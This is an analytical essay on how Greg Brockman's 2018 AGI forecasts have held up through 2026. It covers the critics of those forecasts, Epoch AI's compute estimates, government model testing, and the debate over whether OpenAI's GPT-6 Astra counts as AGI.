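In *Thoughts on short timelines* (late 2018), Tobias Baumann argued that AGI had at most a 1–2% chance of arriving within ten years, against the view that the chance was 10%. If AGI were that close, he expected to see ground-breaking results all the time, and he could think of nothing since March 2016 comparable to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wanted to see, for example, a system that trained on one game and then played many others well. He thought a sudden acceleration was unlikely because technologies that attract heavy investment usually improve smoothly and money can't quickly produce more talented researchers.

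In the part of his post most relevant to Brockman's talk, Baumann also criticised the argument from ignorance. Some people gave AGI a 10% chance simply because no one could be confident either way. The same reasoning would give a 10% chance each to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the global financial system. With ten such independent events, the chance of at least one in the decade would be 65%, which seems far too high given how rarely such things happen.

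This is a good objection to anyone who relies on ignorance alone, but Brockman also offered the growth of compute and the record of deep learning as positive evidence. A commenter on Baumann's post cited the same compute trend in reply. However, OpenAI had no example of the kind of transfer Baumann wanted. Baumann's definition of AGI was also stricter than OpenAI's and much like VentureBeat's. And 1–2% is close enough to Müller's 3% that Baumann could have accepted Brockman's case for some early research while rejecting his view of the timing.

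#### Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks

Synced contrasted Sutskever's keynote with the views of Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus thought deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI on its own and called it "one tool among many". He expected that reaching AGI would involve studying the human mind.

Brockman partly agreed, since he too doubted that bigger models alone would learn to reason. But he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people had learned the wrong lesson from the history of AI. In 1959, he said, the New York Times reported that the perceptron would one day recognise people and instantly translate speech. Critics then spent ten years discrediting the whole approach, and the funding dried up. Experts can evidently dismiss a sound idea too early, although this one took more than fifty years to succeed.

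In May 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere, because a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long.

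The argument holds for a machine that can do everything a person can, but it is weaker for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which a system could meet while still driving badly. It also depends heavily on one man's forecast about cars.

Brooks also disputed the value of preparing early. If AGI is far away, he argued, people will have changed the world in unpredictable ways before it arrives, so no one can say anything sensible now about its threats. Brockman accepted that prediction was hard, and told Fridman that someone in 1950 could hardly have predicted Uber. OpenAI is not known to have replied to Brooks, but its case for preparing rested on the chance that AGI was not far away, which Brooks's argument about a distant AGI doesn't rule out.

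#### The experts in Martin Ford's book

For *Architects of Intelligence*, his 2018 book of interviews, Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Five declined to guess. The other eighteen gave dates ranging from 2029 (the inventor Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (Brooks). Brooks reported the average as about 2099 and later wished his own answer had been 2300.

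Ford asked when AGI would reach even odds, while Brockman's question was whether near-term AGI can be ruled out, so the average is weaker evidence against Brockman than it looks. Someone who gives AGI even odds by 2099 may still see a small but real chance of it within ten years. The range of the answers supports Brockman more, because it is hard to claim that the field knows AGI is far away when leading experts differ by 171 years and several refuse to guess.

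### Measurement and coordination by 2026

Governments now do some of the measuring that Brockman asked for. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models, and independent evaluators such as METR test them too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), an American executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. The government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its September release, and Brockman told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes. But the scheme is voluntary and doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, so OpenAI didn't need the government's approval to release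 Astra.

International coordination began roughly as Brockman had suggested, with the people who measure AI systems. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union launched a network to develop shared methods for testing AI, although China was not a founding member. The American and European systems still work differently. Other governments can't easily adopt benchmarks that the United States keeps classified. The European Commission gained the power to evaluate models on 2 August 2026, but only models already on the market, and only if their documentation is poor or its scientific panel has issued a warning. As The Next Web pointed out, neither the United States nor the European Union had cleared Astra for release, and OpenAI's own classification of the model's risks was still the binding one.

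## How the forecast has held up, 2019 to December 2026

No known source for the talk gives a date for AGI, so the passing of a particular year can't prove it wrong. Brockman's June 2018 testimony is easier to check. He said OpenAI expected the compute trend to continue, which taken literally means a doubling every 3.5 months, and that forecast failed. His safer forecast, of "substantial increases" each year for at least five years, came true.

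### Training compute after 2018

Five more years of the trend would have meant 60 ÷ 3.5, or about 17, doublings, which is a 145,000-fold rise. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the training compute of notable systems. These are the largest runs on its list for selected years:

| Year | System | Type | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | JFT | Vision | 8.4 × 10^20 |
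| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | Vision | 8.7 × 10^21 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Language and images | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | Language, images and speech | 5.0 × 10^26 |

In March 2023, near the end of Brockman's five years, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. That is about 2,400 times as much compute as ResNeXt-101, the largest system on the list when Brockman testified. Compute therefore grew roughly fivefold a year, compared with elevenfold under the trend. GPT-4 used about 60 times less compute than it would have if the trend had held for five years.

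The compute estimate for GPT-4 is rough because it rests on second-hand reports. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page classes it as "speculative", meaning the true value could plausibly be 31 times higher or lower. Even at the top of that range, GPT-4 would have used only about half the compute needed to stay on the trend.

The choice of starting point matters more. OpenAI's chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, at the equivalent of about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, while Epoch's list gives the same program 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less. OpenAI and Epoch probably counted different things. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* explains that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate data. Measured from OpenAI's figure, GPT-4 used only about 150 times more compute than the 2017 record and fell short of the trend by a factor of a thousand.

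This also explains why a 2021 check on the trend, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Epoch's list shows no such standstill, since GPT-3 used about 36 times as much compute as the largest system from two years earlier.

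However, growth in training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch AI found that it fell to about 4.2-fold a year for systems that were among the ten largest when they came out, or 3.3-fold if the AlphaGo programs are included. Its researchers suggest, though not confidently, that earlier experiments were small compared with the computers available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 operations and needed large dedicated clusters. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI now estimates growth of about fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. Most of the growth came from higher spending, which Carey had said the trend would depend on.

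Brockman's safer claim held up well. The record on Epoch's list rose every year from 2018 to 2023, although it rose by only about a third in 2022. The hardware was also conventional, as he had predicted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

Another claim in the same testimony, that data and compute were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks on AI progress", has held up less well. In April 2026, Kantrowitz asked Brockman in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* why OpenAI had shut down its video generator. Brockman answered that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that deciding who got the chips had become more painful over time. Some of this shortage comes from customer demand,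 which isn't a failure of the technology, but compute is still a bottleneck.

Since 2023 the size of the final training run has also become a poorer measure of the total compute used to develop a model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed many of them for experiments and serving users.

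The largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. OpenAI has since done its own largest run yet, for GPT-6 Astra, but no operation count for it is known. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the largest models of 2026. People sometimes instead quote a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year from Epoch's *Data Insights*, but that rate is for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter and doesn't directly measure how much goes into any one model.

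### The route that delivered

When Brockman described OpenAI's capabilities to Congress, he began with OpenAI Five. He mentioned the company's new language model only as an example of a system that could learn from unlabelled text. Epoch AI estimates that this model, GPT-1, used 1.8 × 10^19 operations, about 3,700 times fewer than OpenAI Five eventually used.

The small model turned out to be the more important one. OpenAI increased the training compute of its language models more than a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, in less than five years. This was much faster than the 2018 trend, and it was possible because language models started so far below what the largest computers could do. Their training compute caught up with that of the biggest systems of other kinds around the middle of 2020, and its growth then slowed to about fivefold a year.

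The largest training run on Epoch's list in 2019 was still for a game-playing system, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. No later game-playing system on the list used as much compute.

A likely reason is that an agent that starts from random play learns only about its game, while a model trained on a large share of what people have written learns something about nearly every kind of work. Such a model can also learn without a simulator, unlike OpenAI Five.

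OpenAI still uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises solving problems and learns from its attempts. OpenAI Five learned entirely this way, but Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI now first trains a base model that learns a great deal about the world, then applies reinforcement learning to it. For these models, OpenAI began with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and has been extending the method to tasks that are harder to grade.

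The first premise of the 2018 argument, that one simple technique keeps improving as it gets bigger, needs some qualification. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to scale. Better methods account for the rest, and Brockman could not have known in 2018 that they would arrive in time.

### The tasks Brockman named

Brockman gave Congress two lists of tasks. The first covered the "next step", systems more capable than those of 2018 but still short of AGI. The second gave examples of work an AGI would do better than people.

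| Task | Place in the 2018 testimony | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Devising and performing experiments in chemistry or neuroscience | Next step | Partly done |
| Helping to design better drugs, software and hardware | Next step | Done for software, not shown for drugs |
| Performing surgery better than surgeons | Next step | Not shown |
| Directing thousands of self-driving cars and drones | Next step | Partly done |
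| Starting companies | AGI | Not shown |
| Making business deals | AGI | Not shown |
| Writing books | AGI | Possible, but not shown to be better than people's |

The strongest evidence on experiments comes from AI research. *GPT 6*, a web page tracking OpenAI's model, quotes a report from August 2026 that Astra could take an idea for an experiment, implement it in OpenAI's code, run it and return the results. Given a paper, it could do work that had previously taken a researcher a week. The newsletter Latent Space described one Astra agent managing 20 to 50 others while it monitored its own training runs. The newsletter compared this to a junior AI engineer's job and put the price at about $100 for two days. These experiments run on computers, whereas experiments in chemistry and neuroscience also need someone to handle the samples.

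Software is the clearest success. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the models released around December 2025 went from being able to do about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. His private test was to ask for a copy of a website he had spent months building when he was learning to program. For most of 2025 this took about four hours and several prompts, but in December it took one prompt. The percentages are only his impression, but engineers had started handing over whole designs. For hardware, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* includes printed circuit board layout among the things OpenAI says Astra can do.

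The evidence on drugs is weaker. Axios reported that Astra set records on several biology, chemistry and medical evaluations, but high test scores don't show that it can develop a drug that works in patients.

Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, which is part of what Brockman had in mind. But he described a system that would direct thousands of cars and drones together to deliver ordinary goods or, in extreme weather, emergency supplies. As for surgery, OpenAI's statements about Astra concern work on a computer and give no reason to think the model could operate on a patient.

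The second list has held up less well. In April, Brockman still described an AI running a business for its owner as something in the future. Astra has formatted a legal contract and booked a tennis court in a demonstration, but that falls short of negotiating a deal. Language models can write book-length text, but Brockman said OpenAI had been less able to train them in creative writing because a poem is much harder to grade than a proof.

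A more direct test of ordinary work came on 17 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the institute gave six models real tasks from its own work. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model OpenAI had launched in September. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research institute is a small sample of the economy, and a model can be useful long before it can do an employee's job. But the tasks were office work done on a computer, where these models should perform best.

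### From "line of sight" to "the AGI era"

In 2018 Brockman said only that AGI might be near. By April 2026 he was much more definite, telling Kantrowitz that text models would go all the way to AGI, that the debate over their limits was settled, and that OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI. He said he was "70-80% there" and expected AGI within the next couple of years.

He repeated the figure in court a few weeks later, in early May, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. Lopatto's live post for The Verge, *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026), reports that he put progress towards AGI at 80 percent and described the models as smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) gives Tuesday 5 May as his second day on the stand.

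These percentages are not probabilities, and Brockman never said how anyone could check them, so it is hard to know what they measure. He conceded to Kantrowitz that deciding where AGI begins was then closer to "a vibe" than to science.

Four months after the trial, Brockman stopped giving percentages. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and he ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The headlines made his position sound clearer than it was. According to The Next Web, he said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported his milder remark that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and his comment that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted.

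It was not a formal declaration either. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman said this was no longer the case and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

#### A different definition

In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In April 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz that his own definition was an AI that can do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer. He expected such a system to be "jagged", meaning far better than people at many tasks and worse at some very basic ones.

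The newer definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and requires the system only to be able to do a task, whereas the old one required it to do the task better than people. It is harder to meet in another way, because "almost any" covers more than "most".

In 2018 Brockman placed surgery and directing fleets of vehicles among the tasks that AI systems would do before AGI. When he announced the AGI era in 2026, AI was not yet performing surgery and was only partly able to direct fleets. Progress on computer work had run well ahead of progress in the physical world, and his idea of AGI had changed accordingly. He seemed aware of this. He told Kantrowitz that if someone had shown him the current systems five years earlier, he would have said they were what OpenAI had been talking about, yet they were very different from anything it had pictured.

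### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can reason through situations it has not met before. Astra got the ARC-AGI-3 score with an enhanced harness, the software and tools that surround a model. With the benchmark's standard harness it scored 66%, according to Forlini, but OpenAI's previous best model had scored only 7.8%. Such a result largely answers Baumann's 2018 complaint that no system could carry what it learned over to new problems.

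The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, did not draw Brockman's conclusion from it. After testing Astra, it called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", in a statement quoted by the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but Brockman had already conceded this when he called the models jagged. Walsh is applying the stricter definition of AGI, under which one such failure is enough to disqualify a system. Under OpenAI's definition, the failures would have to cover a large part of the economy's work.

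Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI themselves. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so the 2018 definition contains a value judgement. OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", is unclear about which humans it means and which abilities count. Without a stable definition, she argued, a high benchmark score shows only that a system does well on that benchmark.

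This objection is harder to answer than Walsh's. It also counts against anyone who says with confidence that AGI has not arrived. But a system can clearly fail to meet even a vague definition, and with the 2018 one people can at least check whether employers get better work from the machine than from a person. Epoch's test in November was a small check of this kind, and the models failed it.

Money is also part of the dispute. Jensen Huang agreed that AGI had arrived, but he is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips and is a major partner of OpenAI. Walsh pointed out that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds, and the company was preparing to go public. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less enthusiastic than Brockman, though he had as much to gain. He had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while conceding that it was "sort of" here, or at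 least close.
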